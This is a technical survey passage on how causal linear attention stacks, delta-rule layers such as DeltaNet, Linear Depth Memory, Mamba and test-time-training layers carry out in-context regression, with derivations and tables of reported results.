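Ding and colleagues prove that these coefficients converge. Each layer multiplies their distance from the limit by I − ηT, where T is a triangular matrix of the inner products x_iᵀx_j. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are 1 − η‖x_i‖². The coefficients therefore converge whenever η‖x_i‖² lies between 0 and 2 for every example, however much the examples overlap. With full attention, overlap can prevent convergence. For three identical examples of length one, H = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ has an eigenvalue of 3, so with a step size of 1 each layer would double the error and reverse its sign.

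Two facts determine the limit. Every slot is zero there, so w_j* x_j = y_j at each position. And the weights at position j differ from those at position j − 1 by the single term a_j* x_jᵀ. Solving for a_j* gives

w_j* = w_{j−1}* + (1/‖x_j‖²)(y_j − w_{j−1}* x_j) x_jᵀ.

Ding and colleagues identify this as online gradient descent, with one step of size 1/‖x_j‖² per example. Comparing the two papers' equations, with k for x, v for y and S for w, shows that it is also the delta rule of Yang and colleagues with write rate β_t = 1/‖k_t‖². Their DeltaNet scales all keys to length one, which makes this rate 1. The layers' step size η does not appear in this rule because it affects only how fast the stack converges.

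In *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Sander and Peyré (2024) studied causal stacks that predict the next observation in a sequence, and connected the same limit to the Kaczmarz algorithm of 1937, which solves a system of linear equations by taking one equation at a time and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. Yang and colleagues describe DeltaNet's geometry in similar terms. At β = 1, the matrix I − k_t k_tᵀ is a projection that erases what the state stored along the current key and keeps the other d − 1 directions.

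Ding and colleagues also analyze a stack in which position j divides its sum by j, so that it averages over the positions it sees. In the limit, the weights from position j − 1 first shrink by a factor of (j − 1)/j and then receive the same correction. This is a Gated DeltaNet with a forget gate of (j − 1)/j. The averaging stack needs more layers because the error at position j now shrinks by a factor of 1 − η‖x_j‖²/j, which is close to 1 late in the text.

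### One triangular system

The algebra behind this agreement is the triangular system for the delta rule's write errors. For a write rate of 1 and keys of length one, it becomes

u_t + Σ_{i<t} u_i (k_iᵀk_t) = v_t.

Let A be the matrix with the overlap k_iᵀk_t in row t and column i for i < t, and zeros elsewhere. With the write errors as the rows of U and the values as the rows of V, the system is

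(I + A) U = V.

The limiting coefficients a_i* solve the same system, with labels in place of values. So one slot's contents, summed over all layers, equal the write error that a delta-rule layer computes at that token.

A delta-rule layer solves the system from the top. The first row gives u_1 directly, u_1 and the second row give u_2, and so on along the text. The causal stack with a step size of 1 starts from U = 0 and repeatedly replaces U with V − AU, for all tokens at once. The successive results are V, then V − AV, then V − AV + A²V, so each layer adds one term to a series. Because A has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, its n-th power is zero for n tokens, and the series stops:

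(I + A)⁻¹ = I − A + A² − … + (−A)^{n−1}.

A^m collects all the chains of interference with m links, in which a token interferes with a later one, the correction for that interference interferes with a token later still, and so on. The longest chain among n tokens has n − 1 links, so the stack matches the delta rule exactly after at most n layers, and position t is already correct after t layers. Sander and Peyré prove this for their version of the stack when all inputs have the same length and the step size is one over that length squared. The equivalence also requires every layer to use the same keys, whereas each layer in an ordinary trained model computes new ones.

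The stack reaches the correct write errors after n layers, but it can move further from them along the way. Suppose 64 tokens all have the same key, the first label is 1 and the others are 0. The correct write errors are 1, −1 and then zeros, but the last token's slot grows to about 5 × 10¹⁷ in layer 32 before it returns to zero in layer 64. Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues (2026) point out this growth in the powers of such matrices in *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers*. They also prove that the entries of the inverse itself lie between −1 and 1 for DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA, provided the keys have length one and the gates and write rates do not exceed 1, so large values in the intermediate layers do not imply a large solution. Trained keys are rarely all alike, and the powers of A are smaller when the keys overlap less.

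### How far the limit is from least squares

To measure how much the causal mask increases error, Ding and colleagues built the linear attention stack by hand and ran it on 64 random regression problems. Each problem had 16 dimensions and 40 examples, with noiseless labels and inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With both full and causal attention, the error on the examples fell by a roughly constant factor per layer. The error on new queries fell at the same rate with full attention, but with causal attention it stayed above 0.1 regardless of the number of layers.

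The projections explain the size of this gap. Because the labels have no noise, the true weights satisfy every equation, and each projection removes the part of the remaining weight error that lies along the current input. In 16 dimensions, that is on average one sixteenth of the squared error. The expected query error starts at 16/3, so after n examples it is

(16/3)·(15/16)ⁿ,

which gives 0.40 for n = 40. The formula needs about 98 examples to fall below 0.01, and in the experiment the infinitely deep causal stack needed somewhat more than 100. Least squares recovers the weights exactly from any 16 linearly independent examples. When Ding and colleagues shifted all the inputs by a common offset, the causal limit converged more slowly still, as one would expect when successive projections keep removing nearly the same direction.

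According to this formula, the causal limit becomes correct as the number of examples grows without bound. Ding and colleagues warn that it may not, because online gradient descent generally needs a step size that shrinks over time, and the step size here does not shrink. Their warning applies when labels are noisy, because each step fits the newest label exactly, including its noise, so new noise enters the weights as fast as old noise leaves. If the labels in the experiment had noise of variance σ², the expected error in predicting a query's noise-free label would level off near σ², whereas the error of least squares would keep shrinking.

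Sander and Peyré proved convergence for sequences without noise. In their main case, each observation is the previous one multiplied by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that is fixed within each sequence but differs between sequences. The infinitely deep causal stack's prediction approaches the true next observation as the sequence grows, and for almost all matrices and starting points the error falls exponentially. They obtained similar results for periodic sequences and for softmax attention, and listed the lack of noise as a limitation.

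### What trained causal models do

Ding and colleagues also trained ordinary softmax transformers with 24 layers on three tasks, again with 16 dimensions and 40 examples. In one version, all 24 layers shared their slow weights, making the model more like a repeated algorithm. The table gives squared errors for the regressions and the percentage of wrong answers for the classification.

| Task | Full attention, shared layers | Causal, shared layers | Full attention, separate layers | Causal, separate layers |
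|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.0086 | 0.19 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| Nonlinear regression | 0.00015 | 0.0027 | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
| Classification, three classes | 24.1 | 27.0 | 27.6 | 32.1 |

The causal models did worse everywhere. In a further test, shuffling the examples during training helped them, but full attention still did better overall. The causal model with separate layers has an error of 0.016 on linear regression, while the delta rule, which is the limit of the construction, would have an error of about 0.40 on the same kind of data. The trained model's error is 25 times lower, so it is not computing that limit. The experiment supports the claim that a causal mask makes in-context regression harder, but not that trained causal models run online gradient descent.

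Results from 2023 with language models are harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues pretrained T5 models from scratch in three sizes, once with full attention over the prompt and once with causal attention, and then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the smallest model scored 28.8% with full attention and 28.0% with causal attention. The largest scored 39.5% and 30.5%. Full attention also scored higher at every size on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It lets the model use later words in the prompt when it processes earlier ones, which could improve the answers even if no layer performs anything like a regression.

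A smaller experiment by Sander and Peyré shows more directly how training departs from the construction. They initialized a six-layer causal softmax model with the constructed weights, then trained it to predict the next observation. From about the twentieth observation on, the trained model was more accurate than the infinitely deep version of the constructed model.

The preconditioning method of von Oswald and colleagues, which takes its only gradient step at the end, avoids the bias that the causal mask introduces. To improve its rewritten input x, position t computes the product H_t x = Σ_{i<t} s_i (s_iᵀx), in which the keys and values are the original observations and stay the same in every layer. Only x changes, and other positions never use it. Unfinished results from earlier positions therefore can't affect later ones, and each position converges to the least-squares fit of its own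 data. For the query in the two-token example, with no regularization and a step size of 1, the predictions are 0, −0.48, −0.48 and −0.65 and converge to −0.75, exactly as they do with full attention.

The stack that updates errors sends changing values through the attention layers, and the preconditioning stack sends changing queries. Probes and error curves from small trained models favor the preconditioning stack. This evidence comes from synthetic sequences, so we don't yet know whether large language models use either method.

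Recurrent layers offer a similar choice, since they can apply the preconditioner to the query, as MesaNet does, or to the key used for writing. Tumma and colleagues point out that these two options give different outputs once the preconditioner is only approximate.

### Serial over tokens or serial over layers

A delta-rule layer computes sequentially over tokens, while the equivalent stack of causal linear attention layers computes sequentially over layers. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a delta-rule layer makes 1,000 updates in sequence. A causal linear attention layer processes all the tokens at once, but a stack may need 1,000 such layers to reproduce the delta-rule layer exactly. With 64 layers, an exact match is guaranteed only for the first 64 tokens, and later positions are accurate only if the longer chains of overlaps contribute little.

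Yang and colleagues trained DeltaNet with an algorithm that lies between these extremes. It cuts the text into chunks of C tokens, usually 64 or 128, and solves the triangular system separately within each chunk. The state S at the start of a chunk is not yet available at this point, so the algorithm computes two vectors for each token. One, u_i, is the write error that would result if the chunk started from an empty state. The other, p_i, determines the effect of what the state already contains. The actual write error is then

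u_i − S p_i.

Neither vector depends on S, so a processor can compute both for all chunks at the same time. Only the state has to pass from one chunk to the next, so 4,096 tokens in chunks of 64 take 64 sequential steps instead of 4,096.

The mini-batches in test-time-training layers are a cruder version of the same idea. The layer computes every error from the state at the start of the mini-batch, which amounts to keeping only the first term of the series and dropping A.

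Within a chunk, the usual method still solves the system row by row. Sobczyk and colleagues report that the triangular inversion can take up to about 40% of the running time of a Gated DeltaNet layer. Summing the series by repeated squaring may be faster. Squaring A gives A², squaring again gives A⁴, and combining these powers produces the whole sum in about 2 log₂ n matrix products, or roughly 12 for 64 tokens. A stack of attention layers cannot use repeated squaring, because each layer multiplies by A only once.

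As with the identical keys above, repeated squaring can produce enormous intermediate values, and rounding errors grow with them. When Sobczyk and colleagues used it for whole chunks in a Qwen3.6 model, the model's MMLU score fell from 76.1% to 0.2%. They therefore use repeated squaring only for blocks of about 16 tokens and join the blocks with a more stable recursive formula. On the AI processors they tested, this was up to 4.3 times as fast as existing code for the inversion, and the models kept their accuracy.

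The series can also stop early. *When Good Enough Is Optimal* (2026) finds that about 30 terms capture most of the inverse in Gated DeltaNet, because the inverse's largest entries lie near the diagonal, where they connect nearby tokens. So about 30 layers of causal attention with fixed keys and suitable gates could approximate one Gated DeltaNet layer within a chunk.

The exchange also works, in theory, for layers whose updates are not linear in the state, where no fixed triangular system exists. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer whose state holds several linear models, with the current prediction errors determining how strongly each model changes. Newton's method can compute all the layer's states by repeated passes over the whole text. Each pass replaces the recurrence with a linear approximation around the current guess and solves it for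 all tokens in parallel. Lee and colleagues observe that this approximation has the same structure as the delta rule, so the chunk algorithm could carry out every pass. They have not yet implemented this, and their experiments run the layer one token at a time.

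## Built in or learned: a distinction separate from the direction of the steps

Whether the optimization steps run across tokens or layers is a separate question from whether the update rule comes from the architecture or from training, and all four combinations occur. A delta-rule layer corrects its state at every token because its designers built in that update. The regression stacks of von Oswald and colleagues were not required to implement a gradient step, but training produced weights that behaved like one. Cases like these have led people to call optimization over tokens explicit and optimization over depth implicit, which conflates the two questions.

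*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) introduces Linear Depth Memory, which adds a programmed regression over layers to a transformer. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can make an ordinary Mamba layer behave much like an online learner.

| | Steps over tokens | Steps over depth |
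|---|---|---|
| Built in | DeltaNet: one delta-rule step at every token | Linear Depth Memory: an exact refit after every layer |
| Learned | Mamba trained on regression prompts | Transformers trained on regression prompts |

### A regression over layer outputs

In an ordinary transformer, a layer receives the outputs of earlier layers only as a sum. Linear Depth Memory also lets it look them up. Each token has its own memory, a matrix M that starts at zero and passes from layer to layer. Counting attention and feedforward layers separately, layer ℓ does the following at each token:

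1. It computes a query q_{ℓ−1} from the residual stream and takes x_{ℓ−1} + M_{ℓ−1}q_{ℓ−1} as its input.
2. It computes its output v_ℓ and adds it to the residual stream as usual.
3. It computes a key k_ℓ from the new residual stream and stores v_ℓ under this key.

Storing means refitting the memory to all the pairs so far, so that M_ℓ minimizes

Σ_{i≤ℓ} ‖M k_i − v_i‖² + ‖M‖².

The pair with i = 0 holds the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. The objective is the same as the mesa layer's, with layers in place of tokens, and the same recursive least squares algorithm solves it one layer at a time. The full method also weights the pairs, discounts older ones and splits each output into 16 groups with separate keys and memories.

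Suppose two layers store the pairs of the running example, 1 under (1, 0) and 0 under (0.6, 0.8), and ignore the embedding. The memory ends at about (0.45, −0.13), so it returns 0.45 and 0.16 instead of 1 and 0. The solver is exact, but the problem it solves includes the penalty ‖M‖², which has a large effect when there are only two pairs. The penalty matters less with more layers, but then there are too many pairs for the memory to return exactly. The keys have 8 dimensions, and the smaller of the two models that González-Martínez and colleagues tested stores 49 outputs per token, so in general no matrix can return all of them.

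This recursion is serial, which made it slow to train over tokens. Over depth, it adds only a small computation to steps that already run in order, since layer ℓ + 1 cannot start until layer ℓ has finished. The update can run for all tokens at the same time, so a text of 2,048 tokens needs 49 sequential updates instead of 2,048.

The short chain also makes forgetting less dangerous. Linear Depth Memory discounts its regularizer along with the old pairs, as the unstable gated mesa layer did. But its forgetting factors start at 0.99, and multiplying 49 factors of that size still leaves 61% of the regularizer.

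The remaining overhead is mostly memory during training, since the backward pass needs every M_ℓ. The implementation stores only the last matrix and recovers each earlier one by subtracting the update that followed it. Even so, training a model with 1.7 billion parameters used 94 GiB of memory per processor, compared with 80 GiB for a standard transformer.

González-Martínez and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate for each method. They compared the memory with two other replacements for the plain residual sum. Attention Residuals applies softmax attention to the outputs of earlier layers, or to sums of those outputs over blocks of layers. Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) widens the residual stream to four vectors and learns how to mix them. The figures are perplexities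 on held-out text.

| Model | 400 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 12.73 | 9.48 |
| Attention Residuals, all layers | 12.35 | not trained |
| Attention Residuals, blocks | 12.12 | 9.26 |
| mHC | 12.23 | 9.25 |
| Linear Depth Memory | 12.08 | 9.15 |

Linear Depth Memory had the lowest perplexity at both sizes, though it beat the best alternative by much less than it beat the standard transformer. Its average accuracy across seven tasks was second highest at the smaller size and nearly the same as mHC's at the larger one.

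In shorter runs at 400 million parameters, little of this gain came from solving the regression exactly. Removing the network's searchable memory of its layers raised perplexity by 0.78. Replacing recursive least squares with the delta rule raised it by only 0.06, and replacing it with the plain outer product of linear attention by 0.07, so these cruder ways of fitting the memory kept more than 90% of its benefit. The exact solver's advantage over the delta rule, 0.0041 in loss, is not much larger than the 0.0032 gained by using 8 groups instead of 16.

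Linear Depth Memory also solves a different problem from the regression stacks in the same column of the table. The regression stacks fit the examples in the prompt, which stay the same while successive layers reduce the error on them. Linear Depth Memory fits data from the layers' outputs, and each layer adds another pair. It could fit these pairs as well as possible at every layer without improving the prediction of the next token.

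### Descent that training finds in a recurrent layer

Jiang and colleagues use the standard regression prompt. Each prompt has its own weight vector w*, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and N examples. The inputs x_i are also standard Gaussian, and the labels y_i = w*x_i are noiseless. A single Mamba layer reads the pairs (x_i, y_i) one at a time, then a query with 0 in place of its label. The outer loss is the squared error on the query.

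Mamba keeps a separate hidden vector for each coordinate of its input. The prediction depends on the one for the label coordinate, which follows

h_t = α h_{t−1} + (1 − α) y_t b_t,

where b_t is a trained linear function of the token. The layer reads h with a vector that is a trained linear function of the query. In the terms used so far, b_t is the key and the label is the value. S4, Mamba's predecessor, uses the same b at every token. It can't form the product of an input and its label, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that it cannot learn such tasks in context.

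The proof fixes the decay instead of training it, at the value α = 2^(−1/N), so that a contribution halves over a whole prompt. Training changes only the linear functions that produce the keys and queries, which start from random Gaussian weights. The proof also requires a hidden vector with at least on the order of d² entries for inputs in d dimensions, a small learning rate and a prompt with at least on the order of d examples. Under these conditions, gradient descent on the outer loss converges, with high probability, to weights that make the layer predict w_N x_query, up to one last factor of α, where

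w_t = w_{t−1} + (1 − α)(c y_t x_tᵀ − w_{t−1})

and c is a constant that depends on N and d. The outer loss is then at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N).

This is a gradient step of size 1 − α on ½‖w − c y_t x_tᵀ‖², so Jiang and colleagues call the rule a variant of online gradient descent. The method works because y_t x_tᵀ equals w* on average when the inputs are standard Gaussian, so a running average of these products points toward w*. Unlike the delta rule, the update does not use the prediction error y_t − w_{t−1}x_t. On the running example it ends at a multiple of (1, 0), as linear attention does.

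The missing error term greatly reduces accuracy. With 50 examples in four dimensions, the formula for the trained layer gives an expected loss of about 0.19, while always predicting 0 gives 2. A delta rule that fits each new pair exactly would reach a loss of about one millionth, and least squares is exact after four examples.

Calling the learned method "online" also needs some care because, as with any forget gate, the final state is the same as one full-batch gradient step from zero on a loss that gives older examples less weight. Jiang and colleagues contrast Mamba with a trained transformer, which weights all examples about equally. But the oldest example in their Mamba layer still has about half the weight of the newest, and this ratio follows from the decay they fixed. Their theorem establishes that training finds the right keys and queries, but not that it leads to online steps rather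 than a single full-batch step.

In simulations with four-dimensional inputs, 80 hidden entries and 50 examples, the weight vector recovered from the state turned steadily toward w* as the layer processed the prompt. The loss stayed below the bound for prompts of 4 to 80 examples. The analysis covers only one layer and omits the feedforward layers of a full model.

In an earlier experiment, more of the mechanism had to be learned. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, trained recurrent networks in which each hidden unit has its own learned decay λ, with multiplications before and after the recurrence. After training one with 100 hidden units to imitate a four-dimensional linear attention layer, they could remove 86 units without changing the network's function. Of the remaining units, ten had λ = 1 and summed products of keys and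 values, and four had λ = 0 and held the current query. This matches the smallest construction the researchers knew of. When trained on regression prompts instead, such networks learned the same one-step gradient method as a linear attention layer. Two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, did not learn to imitate attention in this way.

Such a network can express the gradient step but needs on the order of d⁴ parameters, compared with 3d² for linear attention. In *Learning in the Recurrent State*, Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024) designed a recurrent layer called GRIL to take this step with fewer parameters. It processes three neighboring tokens at once, so it can take an input, its label and the next query from separate positions. Each layer's state sums label–input products over the text, and its output applies one full-batch gradient step to the next query. Stacked layers take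 further steps.

GRIL therefore reads a text recurrently but takes its optimization steps over depth. Tian and colleagues chose to take the steps over depth because the examples in a prompt have no natural order, yet an online learner's result would depend on their order. They describe the optimizer as built in, but the weights that pick out tokens within the window are trainable, and they had to check on synthetic tasks that training settles on the intended weights. GRIL thus lies somewhere between the two rows of the table.

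### When next-token training produces a gradient step

The models above were trained on prompts designed as regression problems, whereas language models are trained on next-token prediction. Two papers from 2024 show when next-token training makes a single layer of causal linear attention perform a gradient step. Both use sequences in which x_{t+1} = W x_t, with a new matrix W for each sequence. To keep the mathematics tractable, they restrict W to diagonal matrices whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value one, so each coordinate rotates without changing its magnitude.

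The first condition is that each token must already contain two consecutive observations, as in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) show in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* that softmax attention can build such tokens to any desired accuracy, and that without such tokens the best single layer estimates W by a different method that relies on token positions.

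The second condition concerns the data. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, follow the whole course of training from weights with a simple diagonal structure. If the coordinates of the first observation are independent, have the same distribution with mean zero, and have finite moments, the gradients of all the off-diagonal weights stay at zero. Training then converges to exactly one gradient step, starting from zero, on

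½ Σ_{i<t} ‖x_{i+1} − W x_i‖².

A fixed first observation breaks this condition. Sander and colleagues start every sequence with a vector of ones and find that one gradient step is optimal if the trained matrices must stay diagonal. Zheng and colleagues remove that constraint and prove that training no longer ends at a plain gradient step. They interpret their simulation results, in which the matrices gained nonzero off-diagonal entries but kept strong diagonals, as a preconditioned step.

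Even where the theorem holds, the layer can predict badly. With a Gaussian first observation, its prediction averages only one fifth of the correct value, however long the text. The reason lies in the step size. Because coordinates only rotate, the sum of products along coordinate j grows in proportion to x_{1j}², and a correct prediction would have to divide by this number. One gradient step can only multiply by a constant that is the same for every sequence. For long training sequences, the constant that minimizes the outer loss is the ratio of the average fourth power to the average sixth power of a coordinate, which for a Gaussian with variance σ² is

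3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²).

The prediction is therefore x_{1j}²/(5σ²) times the correct value. This factor averages 1/5 because x_{1j}² averages σ², so training can produce exactly the expected optimizer and still give poor predictions. If the first observation instead has a single nonzero coordinate, whose value is always c or −c, the constant becomes 1/c² and the prediction approaches the correct value.

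### What a built-in rule leaves to training

With keys of length one, each DeltaNet write multiplies the error on the current pair by 1 − β_t. This holds for any slow weights, including random ones, and on any text. A learned rule has no such guarantee. The Mamba result describes the weights to which training converges, and whether its running average estimates w* depends on the input distribution. If the inputs had covariance Σ, the products y_t x_tᵀ would average to w*Σ instead of w*. Fixed weights could correct for this only if Σ were the same in every prompt.

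But the DeltaNet guarantee holds for any key-value pair the layer computes, and training determines the keys, values, queries and write rates. With random matrices, the layer would still take correct gradient steps, but on a meaningless regression. To learn from the examples in a prompt, it needs keys that represent inputs and values that represent the matching labels, and only training can provide these.

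The two rows of the table are therefore more alike than their names suggest. Linear attention also takes a built-in gradient step on a correlation loss over its own keys and values, whatever its weights. When researchers report that a linear attention layer has learned gradient descent, they mean that training has matched those keys and values to the task's inputs and labels, a match that DeltaNet also has to learn.

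Nor does the right update guarantee correct retrieval. Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Integral DeltaNet*, give an example with three keys of length one, where k_1 = k_2 + k_3. The answer stored under k_1 is "no", and the answers under k_2 and k_3 are "yes". Any matrix S satisfies

S k_1 = S k_2 + S k_3,

so if the readings at the second and third keys favor "yes", the reading at the first must favor it too. DeltaNet gets at least one of the three answers wrong however well training chooses the write rates, and Gated DeltaNet does no better. The argument applies to every matrix, so an exact regression would fail as well. Only different keys, or a second state like the one Oh and colleagues add, could fix the error.

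Of the built-in cases, Linear Depth Memory has the strongest guarantee, because its matrix is the exact minimizer after every layer. But if training gave every layer the same key, that minimizer would return little more than an average of the layers' outputs.

The architecture also does not determine whether the rest of the network uses what is read from M as a prediction of a stored value. The regression constrains what M returns at the keys, but the layers read M at queries, which are computed separately. A DeltaNet layer then adds what it reads to the residual stream through trained weights, and no later component has to compare the result with any value.

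Experiments by González-Martínez and colleagues partly show how the network uses these readings. Replacing the token-dependent query with one fixed vector per layer raised perplexity by 0.19, so the query's dependence on the token matters. Feeding each layer only the memory's reading, without the residual stream, raised perplexity by 1.88, which made the model worse than one with no memory. The readings are useful when added to the residual stream, but these results don't show whether later layers use them as estimates of particular earlier outputs.

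## Does the inner loss explain what these layers do?

A layer can follow the gradient of its inner loss exactly and still be useful for some other reason. According to *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the inner loss in LaCT determines each write, while the prediction loss trains the slow weights so that later reads are useful. The two loops optimize different quantities, so connecting them requires an argument.

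In the usual argument, the state is a memory. Each update stores a key-value pair, so that the state returns something closer to v_t when it receives k_t. A later query retrieves that value because it resembles the key. A closer fit to the stored pairs should then give more accurate retrieval and better predictions. If this is right, more inner optimization should help, and optimizing in the wrong direction should do serious harm. The layer should also need its queries, and these should resemble its keys.

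### Four tests in LaCT and ViTTT

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) checked each of these consequences on three models in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. (This is a different Liu from the *Longhorn* one.) Two of the models use LaCT, whose state is a small gated network updated once per chunk of tokens. One is a language model with 760 million parameters, and the other predicts how a scene looks from a new camera position. The third, ViTTT, classifies images, and its state consists of a gated layer and a small convolution. All three use the inner-product loss −f(k)ᵀv.

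In the first test, taking more gradient steps per update at inference lowered the inner loss of trained LaCT models but worsened their performance on both language modeling and view synthesis.

They also trained models from scratch in which each update goes up the inner gradient instead of down, and another set in which the layer reads its state with the key instead of the query. Lower perplexity is better, as is a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures image quality.

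| Model | Perplexity, language | PSNR, view synthesis (dB) | Accuracy, classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. With one figure per model, we can't tell whether the lower perplexities are more than variation between training runs, but neither change made perplexity much worse.

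Finally, they plotted the queries and keys of a trained view-synthesis model in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that keeps similar vectors close together. In every layer, queries and keys occupied different regions, and so did values and outputs. The layer therefore fits its inner network at the keys but evaluates it at queries that lie in a different region.

Liu and colleagues conclude in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that these results contradict the memory explanation. The paper's lay summary on the ICML site contains the milder claim that the memory picture is "incomplete".

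### Linear attention over transformed tokens

Their alternative rests on a theorem. Split the inner network into its last matrix S and everything before it, a function φ with weights Θ, so that f(x) = S φ(x), with no bias added at the end. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η on any loss of the output changes the last matrix by an outer product:

S_t = S_{t−1} + g_t φ_{t−1}(k_t)ᵀ,  with g_t = −η ∂ℓ_t/∂f.

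Here φ_{t−1} is φ with its weights as they stood before the step. Adding up the steps and reading with the query gives

o_t = (S_0 + Σ_{i≤t} g_i φ_{i−1}(k_i)ᵀ) φ_t(q_t).

This has the form of linear attention, with φ_{i−1}(k_i) as the keys, g_i as the values and φ_t(q_t) as the query. For an inner-product loss, g_i is ηv_i. Momentum only multiplies each value by another number.

Liu and colleagues read the formula as a learned way of mixing tokens and use it to explain their four results. Extra steps at inference produce transformed vectors that differ from those the network was trained with. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of g_i, which training can compensate for. Queries and keys don't have to be similar, since they enter the formula in different places. If the key replaces the query, φ_t(k_t) still differs from φ_{t−1}(k_t).

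The formula is correct, but it covers more than the conclusion allows. Let φ be the identity and the loss the squared error. Then

g_t = β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t),

which is the write error u_t of the delta rule, and the formula becomes the write-error form of DeltaNet. So the theorem also applies to a layer that plainly is an online learner. To compute a transformed value, the layer first has to run the learner over all the earlier tokens. In ordinary linear attention, a token's key and value depend only on its own representation.

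LaCT's transformed values contain no prediction error, because its loss is an inner product. Its transformed keys still depend on the past, because each update also changes Θ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they cannot write the output as a simple weighted sum over the history because of this dependence. The theorem therefore describes the online learner in different terms without removing it.

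The formula also doesn't match what LaCT computes with Muon, the optimizer that evens out the singular values of a gradient. LaCT adds up the gradients and then orthogonalizes the total, whereas the formula orthogonalizes each pair's contribution before adding them. For a matrix with a single entry, orthogonalizing means keeping only the sign. If two contributions are 2 and −1, LaCT's method gives 1, the sign of their total, while the formula adds their signs and gives 0.

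The theorem does not cover TTT-Linear, because that model's fast weights include a bias and its output passes through a normalization. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to some other designs that meet the theorem's conditions, but they tested only LaCT and ViTTT.

### Six steps down to plain linear attention

If a layer of this kind is linear attention in practice, its additional parts should contribute little. Liu and colleagues removed these parts one after another, training a new model after each removal. Each row below includes all the changes in the rows above it.

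| Change | Perplexity, language | Change in perplexity | PSNR, view synthesis (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LaCT) | 16.43 | – | 25.94 |
| Update only the last matrix | 15.93 | −0.50 | 25.97 |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 | +0.38 | 25.93 |
| Replace the inner network with one matrix | 16.23 | −0.08 | 25.71 |
| Remove the step size for each token | 16.12 | −0.11 | 25.70 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | −0.15 | 25.70 |
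| Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 | +0.83 | 25.73 |

The paper gives two figures for how much the whole reduction increases perplexity. The section on the reduction gives 0.4, rounded from 0.37, which is the difference between plain linear attention, at 16.80, and LaCT as its designers published it. The introduction gives 0.87, which is the difference between plain linear attention and the best variant in the series, at 15.93.

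Removing orthogonalization, the operation that the theorem handles incorrectly, worsens the result more than any other step in the reduction. With orthogonalization kept, the reduction would have ended at 15.97, better than LaCT.

The first row of changes supports Liu and colleagues better than the theorem does. Once Θ is fixed, the transformed keys no longer depend on earlier tokens, and the last matrix accumulates pairs much as linear attention does, apart from the normalization and Muon. Fixing Θ improved the model by 0.50, so updating the features inside the memory did harm in this setting, even though a more capable learner should have fitted the pairs better. Removing the normalization as well lets the layer process all chunks in parallel and raises throughput to as much as four times its previous level.

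Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, found much the same in models with 160 million parameters. The validation loss was 3.038 with a single matrix as the state and 3.127 with two. A nonlinearity between the two matrices barely helped (3.124), but a fixed nonlinearity after a single matrix lowered the loss to 3.021. They explain the difficulty with two matrices by noting that the pair cW_1 and W_2/c computes the same function for every nonzero c, but the effect of a gradient step on that function depends on c. Outer training then has to find both a good function and a good way to divide it between the two matrices.

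### More steps on a loss without a minimum

When extra inner steps made LaCT worse, each model was running an update it had not been trained with. Outer training had adjusted the keys, values and step sizes for a fixed number of steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch, but the mismatch would also degrade a memory. The experiment shows that the inner loss does not measure quality independently of training. It does not establish whether a network trained with more steps would benefit from them.

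An inner-product loss is also a poor measure of fit. It has no minimum, so it keeps falling as further steps make the response larger, even after the response has overshot the value.

LaCT limits this growth by rescaling its weights to a fixed norm, but rescaling also shrinks the content already stored. Suppose one row of a linear state has length 1, and each step adds a vector of length 0.5 in the same direction, perpendicular to the original row. If the layer rescales the row to length 1 after every step, the old content has length 0.89 after one step and 0.34 after four. The extra steps lower the loss on the newest chunk by erasing content from earlier chunks.

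Changing the number of iterations affects MesaNet much less, because its solver approaches a definite answer and can stop once it is close enough.

In *Vision-TTT*, Kong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also compare models that used different numbers of steps in training. Their image model takes one step on a squared error for every 16 image tokens, whereas ViTTT takes one step on all the tokens together. At the smallest size, their model classified 77.7% of images correctly, against 76.5% for ViTTT. Kong and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the additional steps. But each step uses different tokens, so the additional steps do not refine the fit to the same pairs, and the two models also differ in their inner networks and losses.

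### What outer training can absorb

With an inner-product loss, gradient ascent is almost the same procedure as descent, even though it sounds like deliberate forgetting. Replacing v with −v reverses the sign of the loss, so ascent with values v makes exactly the same updates as descent with values −v. Outer training can negate the values by reversing the sign of W_V.

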